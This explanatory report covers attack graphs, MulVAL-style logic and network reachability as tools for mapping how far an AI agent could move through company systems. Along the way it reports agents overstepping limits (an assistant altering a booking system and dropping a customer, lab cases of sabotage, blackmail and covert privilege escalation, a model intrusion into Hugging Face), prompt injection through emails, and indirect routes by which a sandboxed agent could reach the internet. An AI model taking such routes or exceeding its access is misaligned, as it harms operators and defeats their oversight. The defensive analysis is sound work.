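# Attack graphs and lateral movement by misaligned AI agents inside company systems

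## AI agents inside company systems, and what lateral movement means

In computer security, lateral movement means going from one system or account to others after gaining a first position inside a network. Intruders often start somewhere of little value, such as a receptionist's laptop, and defenders want to know how they could get from there to something like the payroll database. One tool for this is the attack graph, a formal map of the steps open to an attacker, what each step requires, and what the attacker gains from it.

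An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as running code or calling services. Companies now use these agents inside their own networks to read mail, change software and handle purchases. Such an agent already has a place to run and an account with permission to do things, both of which an intruder would first have to obtain. If the agent then acts in ways its operator does not want, somebody has to work out how far through the network it could get from its starting point. This is the same question about lateral movement that has long been asked about intruders, applied to a program the company installed on purpose.

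### What an agent can touch

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), more concretely describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools, possibly with several sub-agents. Under either description, the model alone only produces text, and the tools turn some of that text into changes on a computer.

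An agent's immediate environment is its workspace, which consists of the files it works on and the machine, or walled-off part of a machine, where its commands run. If the operator has restricted what programs in the workspace can reach, engineers call it a sandbox. Outside the workspace, many people and programs use shared services at once, such as mail, calendars, databases and the queue of customer complaints. A coding agent also needs the code repository, where the company keeps its software and the history of every change. A change there can end up running on many other machines. The company also has cloud accounts, through which it rents computers and storage from an outside provider.

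Other agents belong on the list too. An agent may hand part of a job to a sub-agent, or act on what another agent reports. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterpart cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that when an attacker compromises one agent, the harm can spread to any agent that trusts it completely, and to others as well. An agent can therefore reach a system it has no direct connection to by sending a message that another agent acts on.

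How much this matters depends on the deployment. The Frontier Model Forum compares one malicious instruction in two settings. In a tight sandbox with few tools, it does limited damage. If the agent can read widely across the file system and use the passwords and keys stored there, the same instruction could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further, saying that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. That seems a little too strong, since two agents with identical privileges can behave quite differently, but privileges are the part that a company can write down and check.

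### The vocabulary, in one office

A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance can illustrate the basic terms. A company sets up an agent to manage procurement approvals and write to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only at the start.

Suppose the agent runs on one server, the finance system on another and the contract archive on a third. Each of these is a host, a physical or virtual computer that runs programs and communicates over the network. On each host the agent acts under an account, a named identity that the system uses to assign rights and record activity in logs. Both people and programs can have accounts. One agent may have several, and careless administrators sometimes let several agents share one.

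A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity warns that many terms in the field lack a single, consistent definition, and one of its definitions of "credential" is much narrower, covering the record that binds an identity to the means of proving it. A key works for whoever presents it. If the finance system accepts the agent's key, it will accept the same key from a thief, and the log will show the agent's name in both cases.

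A privilege is a right to perform an action on a resource, such as reading contracts or approving payments below a certain sum. According to a note in NIST's entry for *privilege*, an authority defines privileges and embodies them in policy or rules. Systems may in practice allow more than the authority decided to allow, because the rules contain mistakes or the software has flaws.

Suppose the agent, while looking for an old invoice, finds a key to the contract archive's maintenance account that nobody meant it to have. If it uses the key to enter the archive under that account, it has moved laterally. If the account can also rewrite signed contracts, the agent has also achieved privilege escalation, meaning it has gained a privilege the company did not grant for the task. The two often occur together, but a program can gain administrator rights without leaving its host, or move to a neighbouring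 host where it can do no more than before.

*Lateral Movement*, by MITRE, a US non-profit whose definitions much of the industry uses, covers the techniques adversaries use to enter and control remote systems, often by way of several systems and accounts. MITRE defines privilege escalation as an adversary trying to gain higher-level permissions. Both definitions assume hostile intent. For agents, it is better if the terms describe only the route taken and the permissions gained, since an agent may move from one host to another merely because the file it needs is there. MITRE also notes that intruders may be harder to notice when they use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools, which is how an agent does all of its ordinary work.

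Some agents don't need to escalate their privileges to cause harm. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see every meeting in the company, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The procurement agent could likewise do most of the conceivable damage, such as approving false payments or altering contracts, with the access the company originally gave it.

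A threat model describes who or what might do harm, where they start, what they can do, what they might be after and what stands in their way. NIST defines threat modeling more formally, as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of the attack and defence sides of an entity, which may be a single application or a whole environment. A threat model for the procurement office would usually start with a stranger on the internet who has no access. If the attacker is the agent, it starts with an account on the finance system.

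Whether the old methods still work after that change is partly a matter of opinion so far. In January 2026, NIST asked industry and researchers about the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found widespread agreement that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant to agents but will need adapting.

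### A catalogue of attacks and a map of one network

MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue, is the best-known reference work on what attackers do. MITRE's *Get Started* explains its levels. A tactic, such as lateral movement or privilege escalation, is the reason for an action. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is the particular way a known attacker has carried out a technique. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems.

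The catalogue gives defenders a shared vocabulary. Two companies can use it to compare what they saw, and a team that tests defences can plan an exercise around the habits of a known group. But the catalogue is the same for every company, so it can record that attackers have used legitimate credentials to move from host to host, but not whether one company's procurement agent has a key that opens the contract archive. A graph of that company's network does contain such facts, though it goes out of date when an administrator changes the key. The two work well enough together, with the catalogue supplying the kinds of step and the network's configuration determining which of them exist there and in what order someone could take them.

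MITRE warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Not every technique applies to every organisation, attackers can usually perform a technique in more than one way, and the catalogue documents only behaviour observed in the real world. The last limit matters more for agents, because the records come overwhelmingly from intrusions by people. The October release added techniques that involve AI, but nobody has decades of case files on agents that turn against their operators, so a company could cover every entry and still be unprepared for such agents.

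### Who the attacker is

The term "AI attacks" covers situations that have little in common. Often a human outsider uses AI as a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes malicious actors who build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. MITRE says the October release of ATT&CK includes a campaign of this sort, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Such an attack can target an organization that runs no AI agents. NIST told respondents that it was not seeking comments on this kind of misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum also treats it separately from agent security.

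An outsider may instead hijack an agent that belongs to the company and use its access for their own purposes. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent that reads the inbox follows them, collecting sensitive messages and forwarding them to the stranger. This is called prompt injection, and it works because the agent does not clearly separate its operator's instructions from the other text it reads. An attacker can also start with a component that an agent relies on. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises the outside scheduling component used by a company's support agent, then moves laterally to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

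This report covers AI agents that act against their operator's wishes even though no outsider has tampered with the model or planted instructions in the emails it reads. NIST treats this as a separate category of risk, in which "uncompromised models" may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, for instance because they pursue misaligned objectives.

Writing on this topic does not always distinguish hijacked agents from misaligned ones. The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase "misaligned agent actions" for anything consequential that an agent does outside its intended scope, whether the cause is a prompt injection or an accumulation of errors. This makes some sense, because a hijacked procurement agent and a misaligned one start from the same host with the same credentials, and one map of what those credentials can reach would serve for both. The defences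 differ, however. The Frontier Model Forum passes on a rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing the untrusted content stops a prompt injection sent by email, but an agent that misbehaves of its own accord doesn't depend on such content, so only the limits on access and communication help against it.

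The same agent may be an insider at one company and an intruder at another. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* calls the intrusion accidental.

### What counts as misaligned

A misaligned agent is one that pursues something its developer or operator does not want, whatever the cause. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, defines misalignment similarly: the model's goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. Neither definition requires malice, a secret plan, or any view about whether a language model "really" wants things.

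Ordinary conduct therefore qualifies. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The user had asked for a place in a class. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it, according to a notice on the case from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). No one seems to have intended harm, but an agent that behaved this way with access to a finance system would be a serious risk.

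More alarming behaviour has also been recorded, mostly in laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues list sabotage, blackmail and covert privilege escalation, meaning a model's secret attempt to access a restricted tool. They add that models that behave this way in artificial tests may not do so once deployed. The broad definition covers both an agent that commits sabotage and an overeager booking assistant. In both cases, the operator needs to know which systems the agent can reach.

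Plain mistakes are harder to classify. Pistillo and colleagues treat them separately from misaligned actions, while the Australian Signals Directorate discusses misread instructions under goal misalignment. An agent's persistence probably predicts lateral movement better than its motive does. An agent that deletes the wrong file by accident is unlikely to then make a series of mistakes that all lead towards the same database. But an agent that keeps working at a task and looks for another way whenever something blocks it could quite possibly reach it.

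Nobody can yet guarantee that a given agent is free of such tendencies, so some tests, called control evaluations, check whether safeguards would prevent harm even if the agent were trying to cause it.

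## Attack graphs: conditions, steps and goals

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as a compact record of every path through a system that ends with the intruder succeeding. The graph consists of points, called nodes, connected by arrows, called edges. The definition does not specify what the nodes and edges represent. Researchers have used two approaches, and the choice between them greatly affects the graph's size.

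Attack graphs are built from conditions and steps. A condition is a statement about the system that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the agent can run commands on its own server". A step is an action an attacker can take. It has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and postconditions, which are true afterwards.

The procurement agent that came across a key to the contract archive can use it to enter the archive if three preconditions hold: the agent can run commands on its server, it can read the file that holds the key, and the network lets its server connect to the archive. The postcondition is that the agent has the maintenance account's access to the archive. If that account can also rewrite contracts, the agent can take a further step, whose postcondition is an altered contract. An administrator who looked at each of these conditions separately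 might not worry about any of them.

### Nodes as whole states

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) described one of the earliest attack-graph systems. Swiler and Phillips worked at Sandia National Laboratories and credited the basic idea to their colleague Fred Cohen. They criticized the scanning tools of the time, which checked each machine against a "laundry list" of weaknesses but did not show how an attacker could link them.

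The method takes three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and their conditions, a configuration file describes the actual machines and connections, and an attacker profile lists the skills and tools the analyst assumes the attacker has. One way to build the graph is to work backwards from the goal by finding the templates that end there, filling in the names of real machines, and then looking for templates that end at the nodes just added. Each node represents a stage of an attack and records which machines the attacker has got into, with what level of access, and what has changed so far. A node can also "overwrite" parts of the configuration file, so a network connection cut in one step stays cut in later steps.

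In the paper's worked example, the attacker begins with an ordinary user account on one workstation. Swiler and Phillips note that this attacker could be an insider or someone who had got past the firewall. Attack graphs have therefore never required an outside attacker, although most later examples start with one on the internet. Swiler and Phillips acknowledged that they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, and they pointed out that the templates and configuration file would be very useful to an attacker who obtained them.

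In 2002 Oleg Sheyner, Jeannette Wing and colleagues gave this kind of graph an exact definition, in a paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprinted. A state is a complete description of the network and the intruder at one moment, with every condition settled as true or false. An attack graph is then a tuple

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ)

where S is a set of states, τ is the set of pairs of states that a single step connects, S₀ contains the initial states, and Sₛ contains the success states, in which the intruder has reached the goal. An attack is a finite sequence of states that starts in S₀, follows τ at every move and ends in Sₛ.

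Sheyner's group built such graphs using model checking, a technique engineers developed to find errors in circuits and protocols. A model checker takes a formal model of a system and a property that should always hold, such as "the intruder never has administrator rights on the database host". If the property can fail, an ordinary model checker outputs one sequence of events that breaks it. The group modified an existing checker to output all such sequences, combined into one graph.

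They proved that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning it contains every attack the model permits, and succinct, meaning every state in it lies on some successful attack. Both guarantees are relative to the model, so the graph will not contain a kind of step that nobody entered into the model.

### Why state graphs explode

A network described by n yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ possible states, because each condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 states and twenty give more than a million. The small example in the 2002 paper has two target hosts behind a firewall. Describing its state takes 91 bits, so it has 2⁹¹ conceivable states, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷.

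That number is an upper limit, and preconditions rule out most of the states it counts. In the example, only 101 states were reachable from the start, and the tool finished in about five seconds. When the group added two hosts, four kinds of step, and some flaws and firewall settings, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190 and the tool took two hours to build the graph.

The worst case arises when the steps are independent. If three servers are all open to attack from the start, the attacker may have taken none of them, any one, any two or all three, which makes eight states with twelve edges between them. The attacker can take the three servers in six different orders, all of which end in the same state. With n such servers there are 2ⁿ states and n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but an administrator learns from the graph only that all n servers are open.

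Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried Sheyner's tool on a network of ten hosts with five flaws each. The tool took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with ten million edges.

Faster computers have raised the limit but not removed it. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, used a university computing cluster to build the state graph of a simulated network of 150 computers, about as many as a small company has. A fifth of the computers had a flaw that an attacker could use. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and filled 13.5 gigabytes. Adding more machines from the cluster made the job slower, because the program spent longer merging the partial graphs.

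### Monotonicity

In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed a solution based on their observation, recounted by Ou and colleagues, that in most attacks the intruder keeps the privileges already gained while going further. The assumption that an attacker never loses abilities is called monotonicity.

The saving is easiest to see as a procedure:

1. List the conditions that are true at the start.
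2. Go through all the steps. Wherever a step's preconditions are all on the list, add its postconditions.
3. Repeat until a complete pass adds nothing new.

No condition ever leaves the list, so each of the n conditions can enter it only once. At most n passes can add a condition, and one last pass adds nothing. With m steps, the procedure therefore checks a step at most (n + 1) × m times. For 91 conditions and 100 steps, that is 9,200 checks, compared with 2.5 × 10²⁷ conceivable states. The procedure runs in polynomial time, which means the work grows as a fixed power of the input size rather than exponentially. The order of steps also stops mattering. In the example of the three open servers, the procedure adds all three conditions in one pass, without listing the six possible orders.

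Ou and colleagues estimated, conservatively, that the work in the 2002 algorithm could grow as N⁶ for a network of N hosts, so doubling the number of hosts would multiply the work by 64. In *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, Lippmann and Ingols (2005) rated this algorithm the best published by then, but expected it to handle hundreds of hosts at most, while large companies had tens of thousands. No system in their review had analysed a network of more than 20 hosts.

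A monotone attack graph can't represent an attacker losing something it has. Suppose the procurement agent can get into the contract archive only by a step that restarts its own server, and the restart permanently ends its session on the finance system. If the goal needs access to both systems at once, the agent cannot reach it. The graph will still contain a route to the goal, because it treats the agent as having finance access after the restart. As long as every precondition requires something to be true, ignoring losses can add impossible attacks to the graph but cannot hide real ones.

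Preconditions that require something to be false are harder to handle. In the 2002 example, the intruder had to gain administrator rights on the database host without setting off an alarm. The attacker can lose the condition "the alarm has not sounded". A graph of whole states tracks this easily, but a monotone analysis has to leave the alarm out or fix its value in advance. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) notes the same weakness in later logic-based graphs, which cannot properly trace causes through rules that contain a "not", and mentions an extension by Saha that handles them.

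Ou and colleagues defended the simplification by arguing that nearly every attack stems from how someone configured the network, and that an analysis at that level can ignore the details of what a particular step destroys. That seems right for an administrator who wants to know which settings to change. The argument is less convincing for judging whether defenders could stop an intruder halfway by cancelling a key, because the model leaves out such events.

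Other definitions allow steps to remove conditions. In *Safety Graph* (2026), which deals with computer-controlled machinery, every step has a list of conditions it adds, post⁺, and a list of conditions it deletes, post⁻. If P is the set of conditions that hold on a host before the step, the step removes post⁻ from P and then adds post⁺, so the set afterwards is P′ = (P \ post⁻) ∪ post⁺. Monotonicity means that post⁻ is always empty.

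### Nodes as single conditions and steps

If access can only accumulate, the graph can have one node for each condition and one for each step, instead of a node for each whole state. Ou and colleagues call this a logical attack graph. They say it shows why an attack can happen, whereas the older kind of graph shows how it can happen, as a series of snapshots.

Their formal definition has six parts, (Nᵣ, Nₚ, N_d, E, L, G):

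- Nₚ is the set of primitive facts, conditions that come straight from the network's configuration, such as "the network lets the agent's server connect to the archive".
- N_d is the set of derived facts, conditions that hold because of some step, such as "the agent can enter the archive".
- Nᵣ is the set of derivation nodes, each of which is one application of a rule, or in the plainer terms used so far, one step.
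- E is the set of edges. They run from a derived fact to the steps that could yield it, and from each step to the facts it needs.
- L labels every node with its fact or its rule.
- G is the attacker's goal, which is one of the derived facts.

The edges point from each effect to its causes, so a reader can start at the goal and trace what it depends on.

A step in the graph is an AND node, because all of its preconditions must hold. A derived fact is an OR node, because any one of the steps leading to it is enough. For example, one step into the archive requires both the key and the connection. If a colleague's shared account would also let the agent in, the fact "the agent can enter the archive" has two steps beneath it, and either is enough. A defender can block a step by removing one of its preconditions, but must block every step leading to a derived fact to make that fact false.

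Logical attack graphs can contain loops. Control of a machine lets an attacker change the files on it, and changing the right files can give an attacker control of the machine. Each fact then appears to support the other, though an attacker must first gain one of them another way. Ou and colleagues noted that these circular edges clutter the graph, but that deleting every edge that closes a loop would remove some that belong to genuine attacks. They outlined a test for identifying the useless edges and left its implementation for future work.

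### Attack trees

The AND and OR nodes resemble those in an attack tree. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) used the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the root. Below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the eavesdropper must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination in it.

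The analyst marks each end point as possible or impossible, then works upward from there. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. The analyst can calculate costs in the same way, giving an OR node the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the total cost of its children.

*Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, later gave such trees a mathematical definition. An attack is a collection of components, and a tree stands for a set of attacks. One example lists three ways into a building: {steal key, open door}, {force lock, open door} and {pick lock, open door}. The definition forbids loops and deliberately leaves out order in time and other causal relations between components, so the first attack does not record that the key must be stolen before the door is opened.

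Researchers disagree about how closely attack graphs are related to attack trees. Mauw and Oostdijk thought attack graphs belonged to an entirely different field. Ou and colleagues described their logical attack graph as a special case of Schneier's attack tree, and Lippmann and Ingols included Schneier's work in their review of attack-graph papers.

The logic is much the same, and the bigger difference in practice is where the contents come from. A person writes an attack tree by thinking of a goal and then of ways to achieve it, possibly over several months and with help from colleagues. Schneier admits there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. A program builds an attack graph from a description of one network, and can rebuild it the next day if the description has changed. The graph is no use to another company, though an attack tree for a safe would apply to any safe of the same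 model.

### MulVAL: facts and rules

The best-known program of this type is MulVAL, short for "Multihost, multistage Vulnerability Analysis". Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel built it at Princeton University and described it in *MulVAL* (2005). The 2006 work on logical attack graphs extended it. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) calls MulVAL a widely used open-source tool and applies the same kind of graph to the software that companies obtain from others.

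MulVAL treats the whole question as one of logic. It uses Datalog, a simple language with two kinds of sentence. A fact is a statement that somebody declares true, for instance that the web server accepts connections from the internet. A rule is an if-then statement with gaps for names. With the names simplified, MulVAL's rule for moving on through a network looks like this:

```
canConnect(Attacker, HostB) :-
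    canRunPrograms(Attacker, HostA),
    networkAllows(HostA, HostB).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". The rule means that an attacker can connect to host B if the attacker can run programs on some host A and the network allows A to connect to B. Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, and the program tries every name that fits. Datalog applies all the rules to all the facts, adds the facts that follow, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. This is the monotone procedure described above, and Ou and his co-authors make the assumption explicitly: once the program has derived that an attacker can gain a privilege, that fact stays true for the rest of the analysis.

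The graphs stay small because no rule in MulVAL has gaps for more than two hosts, like A and B in this rule. In a network of N hosts, there are at most N × N ways to fill them. Ou and colleagues used this in 2006 to prove that the number of derivation steps and the size of the finished graph grow no faster than N². In their tests, the running time grew somewhat faster, between N² and N³ in the worst case, but an ordinary PC with one gigabyte of memory could handle 1,000 fully connected hosts.

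Most of the facts come from software. A scanner on each host reports what the host runs and which known flaws it has. A public database lists what each flaw would let an attacker do, and a firewall management tool can list the permitted connections. People have to write down who the users are, where the important data is and who may see it. The rules describe general kinds of attack rather than individual flaws, so a newly discovered flaw usually requires a new fact but no new rule. The 2005 version had 393 lines of rules.

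### A small network, worked through

The 2005 paper's example has three machines. A web server sits in a buffer zone between two firewalls, and a file server and a workstation sit behind the inner firewall. The workstation represents many identical workstations in the real network. It loads its shared programs from the file server, so the administrators have to install each program only once. It also stores a project plan. The company's policy allows anyone to read the web pages, users to do anything with the project plan, and administrators to do anything with any data. It forbids everything else.

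In the example, Ou and his co-authors supposed that the scanner had found a flaw in the web server's software and another in the file server's. Each flaw would let anyone who can connect to the machine run programs on it. The attacker starts on the internet. From these facts, MulVAL derives the following chain.

| | Derived conclusion | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker can connect to the web server | The attacker is on the internet, and the outer firewall admits web traffic |
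| 2 | The attacker can run programs on the web server | Conclusion 1 and the flaw in the web server's software |
| 3 | The attacker can connect to the file server | Conclusion 2, and the network lets the web server connect to the file server |
| 4 | The attacker can run programs on the file server as its administrator | Conclusion 3 and the flaw in the file server's software |
| 5 | The attacker can change the shared programs | Conclusion 4, and the programs are stored on the file server |
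| 6 | The attacker can run programs on the workstation | Conclusion 5, and the workstation loads its programs from the file server |
| 7 | The attacker can read the project plan | Conclusion 6, and the plan is stored on the workstation |

MulVAL derives everything the attacker can do, then compares the list with the policy. This comparison is the only step that needs a "not", which is safe to use there because no more conclusions are being added to the list. MulVAL found three violations, since the attacker could read the project plan, change it and change the web pages. None of these required a flaw in the workstation itself. Ou and his co-authors then changed the facts, moving the web pages onto the web server and blocking connections from the buffer zone to the inner network. When they ran the analysis again, they found no violations.

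The 2006 paper adds a second way to reach conclusion 5. If the file server's sharing settings are too permissive, an attacker on the web server can change the files without using the flaw in the file server. "The attacker can change files on the file server" is then an OR node with two steps beneath it. Repairing only the flaw would leave the second route open, but both routes require the attacker to get into the web server first.

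The researchers also ran MulVAL on the real network that inspired the example, which had about 700 users. The workstations there had four known flaws, but only one led to a policy violation, and the administrators fixed that flaw. Only somebody who already had access to a workstation could exploit the other three. Because only trusted users had that access, the administrators could leave those flaws alone and avoid restarting machines that had been running for months.

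That was a sensible decision in 2005, but it depended entirely on the assumption that the users could be trusted. MulVAL's rules for exploiting a flaw apply only to users the analyst has marked as malicious. If a company gave an AI agent an account on such a workstation and listed it as a trusted user, the graph would leave out every route in which the agent itself exploits a flaw. To include those routes, the analyst would have to enter as a fact that the agent is malicious, even if they only suspected it.

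### What a finished graph means

If F is the set of facts and R the set of rules, a goal g appears in the graph when

F ∪ R ⊢ g

which means that g follows from the facts and rules by logic alone. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* makes a virtue of this, because the graph contains exactly those facts and rules that lead to the compromise, and a sceptical administrator can check each of them.

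A path in an attack graph shows that an attack is possible, but not that it is likely. Conclusion 6 in the table holds only because some user of the workstation will eventually run one of the altered programs. MulVAL derives it in the same way as the conclusion that the web server accepts web traffic, and does not account for whether the user takes an hour or a year, or notices something odd. Swiler and Phillips assigned a probability or a cost to each edge, but those numbers are added to the graph and someone has to estimate them.

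A goal that is absent from the graph may still be reachable, because the graph shows only what can be derived from F and R, and both are incomplete in practice. The 2005 version of MulVAL could analyze 169 of the 202 flaws then on file for one version of Linux, or 84%. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or corrupt data, because the public database did not specify which data.

The facts used to build an attack graph can also be wrong. Lippmann and Ingols warned that scanning a network from a single address tests only a few of a firewall's rules, so an analyst who relies on such scans can seriously underestimate how many connections between machines are possible. They also cited an estimate that an analyst needs between ten minutes and several hours to work out the preconditions and postconditions of one attack component.

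Supplying the rules is still a problem. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that tools like MulVAL can work out what is reachable only once the rules exist, and that experts have traditionally written these by hand. It proposes a framework that extracts preconditions and postconditions from written reports on past attacks and turns them into Datalog-style rules, which should help with attacks that someone has already described.

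For flaws that nobody has found yet, the 2005 paper uses a cruder method. MulVAL can add a hypothetical flaw in one program to its facts, check the policy, and then repeat this with the next program. On a simulated network of 1,000 hosts with 20 kinds of program, checking the hypothetical flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds. If no pair leads to a policy violation, the network can withstand two unknown flaws of the kinds the rules cover.

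## Reachability: direct routes, indirect routes and their weights

MulVAL's rule for moving through a network depends on whether the network lets host A connect to host B. A company with a thousand hosts has about a million such pairs, and many of the important ones are connected only indirectly. Reachability means that a chain of permitted or possible steps leads from one point to another.

Suppose the procurement agent's server can connect to a file server, the file server to a mail server, and the mail server to the internet. These three direct connections create three indirect routes: from the agent's server to the mail server, from the file server to the internet, and from the agent's server to the internet. Each indirect route is a transitive path, which runs through one or more intermediate systems. The transitive closure of the direct connections is the list of all six pairs in which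 the first system can reach the second, directly or indirectly.

The same idea works for any number of hosts. Let D be a grid with a row and a column for every host, and a 1 wherever the row's host can connect directly to the column's host. Multiplying D by itself, with "or" in place of addition, gives a 1 wherever a chain of exactly two connections exists. For n hosts the closure is

R = D ∨ D² ∨ … ∨ Dⁿ

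because any longer chain visits some host twice. Standard algorithms need about n³ operations to find R, which is little work for a computer even when n is 1,000.

This calculation treats a connection as enough to move between hosts. A step in an attack graph may also need a key, so a closure over connections alone can list routes that nobody can use. It can also miss routes, because a connection is only one way a system can affect another.

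### Networks, identities and services

Suppose the network lets the agent's server connect to the contract archive, and the agent's account can read contracts there but not change them. The archive also has an export function that emails a contract to any address the requester enters. The agent has no permission to send mail outside the company, and its server has no outside connection. The archive has both the permission and the connection, and it sends the message under its own account.

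A service that acts on a caller's behalf can thus add a route that does not appear in the network's rules or the caller's own permissions. An analyst who checked only the agent's connections and permissions would correctly conclude that the agent itself cannot send mail outside the company, but would miss that a contract could still leave through the service.

*On Static Reachability Analysis of IP Networks* (Xie, Greenberg and colleagues, 2005) gave the network part of reachability an exact definition. Data crosses a network in packets, small units labelled with a source, a destination and other details. Routers forward the packets, and filters discard some of them. The paper therefore defines reachability between two hosts as the set of all packets the network will carry from one to the other. Two links in a row carry only the packets that both let through (the intersection of their sets),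 while alternative routes together carry any packet that at least one of them lets through (the union).

If the first link of a route carries web and database traffic, and the second carries database traffic and mail, only database traffic gets to the far end. If another route carries only mail, the two routes together carry database traffic and mail. The closure calculation works as before, with sets of packets instead of ones and zeros.

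Routers choose new routes when links fail, so the set can change from minute to minute. Xie and colleagues therefore defined two bounds. The upper bound contains every packet that could get through in at least one of the network states under consideration, and the lower bound contains only those that get through in all of them. If the network may use either of the two routes just described, the upper bound is database traffic and mail, and the lower bound is empty. The upper bound matters more for keeping systems apart, because a packet outside it cannot get through on any route the network might choose.

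Their example is a company with two sales offices, where only the accounting machines may contact the central database servers. The operators plan to add two backup links. The analysis shows that the new route from the first office runs through a filter written for the second, which would discard the first office's database traffic when the backup was needed. It also shows that some traffic the second office was supposed to keep inside could now get out. Test messages would not reveal either mistake, because the backup links stay idle until something breaks.

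### What the cloud tools compute

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, has built this kind of analysis into products. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes its tool Tiros, which takes three inputs: a formal specification of how AWS's network components behave, a snapshot of one customer's configuration, and a query, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in remotely to any of the customer's machines. One version of the specification has over 240 rules in Datalog, the language MulVAL uses. Tiros answers queries without sending any packets. On 10,000 randomly selected customer networks, its faster solver needed about 1.4 seconds for a typical query.

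One of Tiros's rules is a simple transitive closure. Under this rule, a machine can tunnel to another if it can log in there directly or through a chain of intermediate machines. This lets Tiros follow routes that no single packet could take, as long as someone has written a rule for that kind of hop.

AWS's Reachability Analyzer uses the Tiros model to check whether one chosen point can reach another, according to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* says that the service shows only the shortest path if there are several, and that when it names a component that blocks a path, others may be blocking it too. Intermediate components can include load balancers and firewalls but not ordinary virtual machines, so an analyst would have to check each leg of a relay through a virtual machine separately. The service also doesn't support firewall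 rules that consist of lists of domain names, which are an obvious way to limit which websites an agent may contact. A related service, Network Access Analyzer, looks for paths that match a pattern the customer has defined. It too works only from the configuration, according to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026).

AWS has separate tools for identities. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) presents Zelkova, which translates access policies into logic and checks whether they have the properties a customer wants. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the engine behind another service, which condenses complicated policies into short statements of who has access to a resource. These tools could establish that the procurement agent may read contracts and that its server can connect to the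 archive. The export function is part of the archive's own program, so somebody who knows that program would have to add it to the map by hand.

### "No direct internet access"

Backes and Bayless's paper on Tiros includes a small network with two sections. Two web servers are in a section with a route to the internet, and a database server is in the other, which has only local routes. An administrator can truthfully report that the database server has no direct internet access.

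This is a statement about one entry in D, the grid of direct connections. "No path to the internet" concerns R and requires much more checking. The database server's local routes lead to the section with the web servers, which can communicate with the outside. If a program on a web server accepts a request from the database server and makes an outside request in response, information can travel from the database server to the internet. A purely packet-level analysis will correctly find no route, because the web server sends new packets of its own instead of forwarding the database server's packets.

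The same applies to an agent in a sandbox. Removing the sandbox's internet connection rules out direct access. To show that no indirect route remains, the company must list every system the sandbox can still contact, find out how each responds to requests, and then repeat this for the systems those can contact. A single shared service for downloading software or converting documents may be enough to connect the sandbox to the internet.

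A path may carry only some kinds of traffic. A download service that fetches only approved files gives an agent far less access than one that fetches from any address it receives. A transitive closure that records only ones and zeros shows both as the same connection.

### Blast radius and cuts

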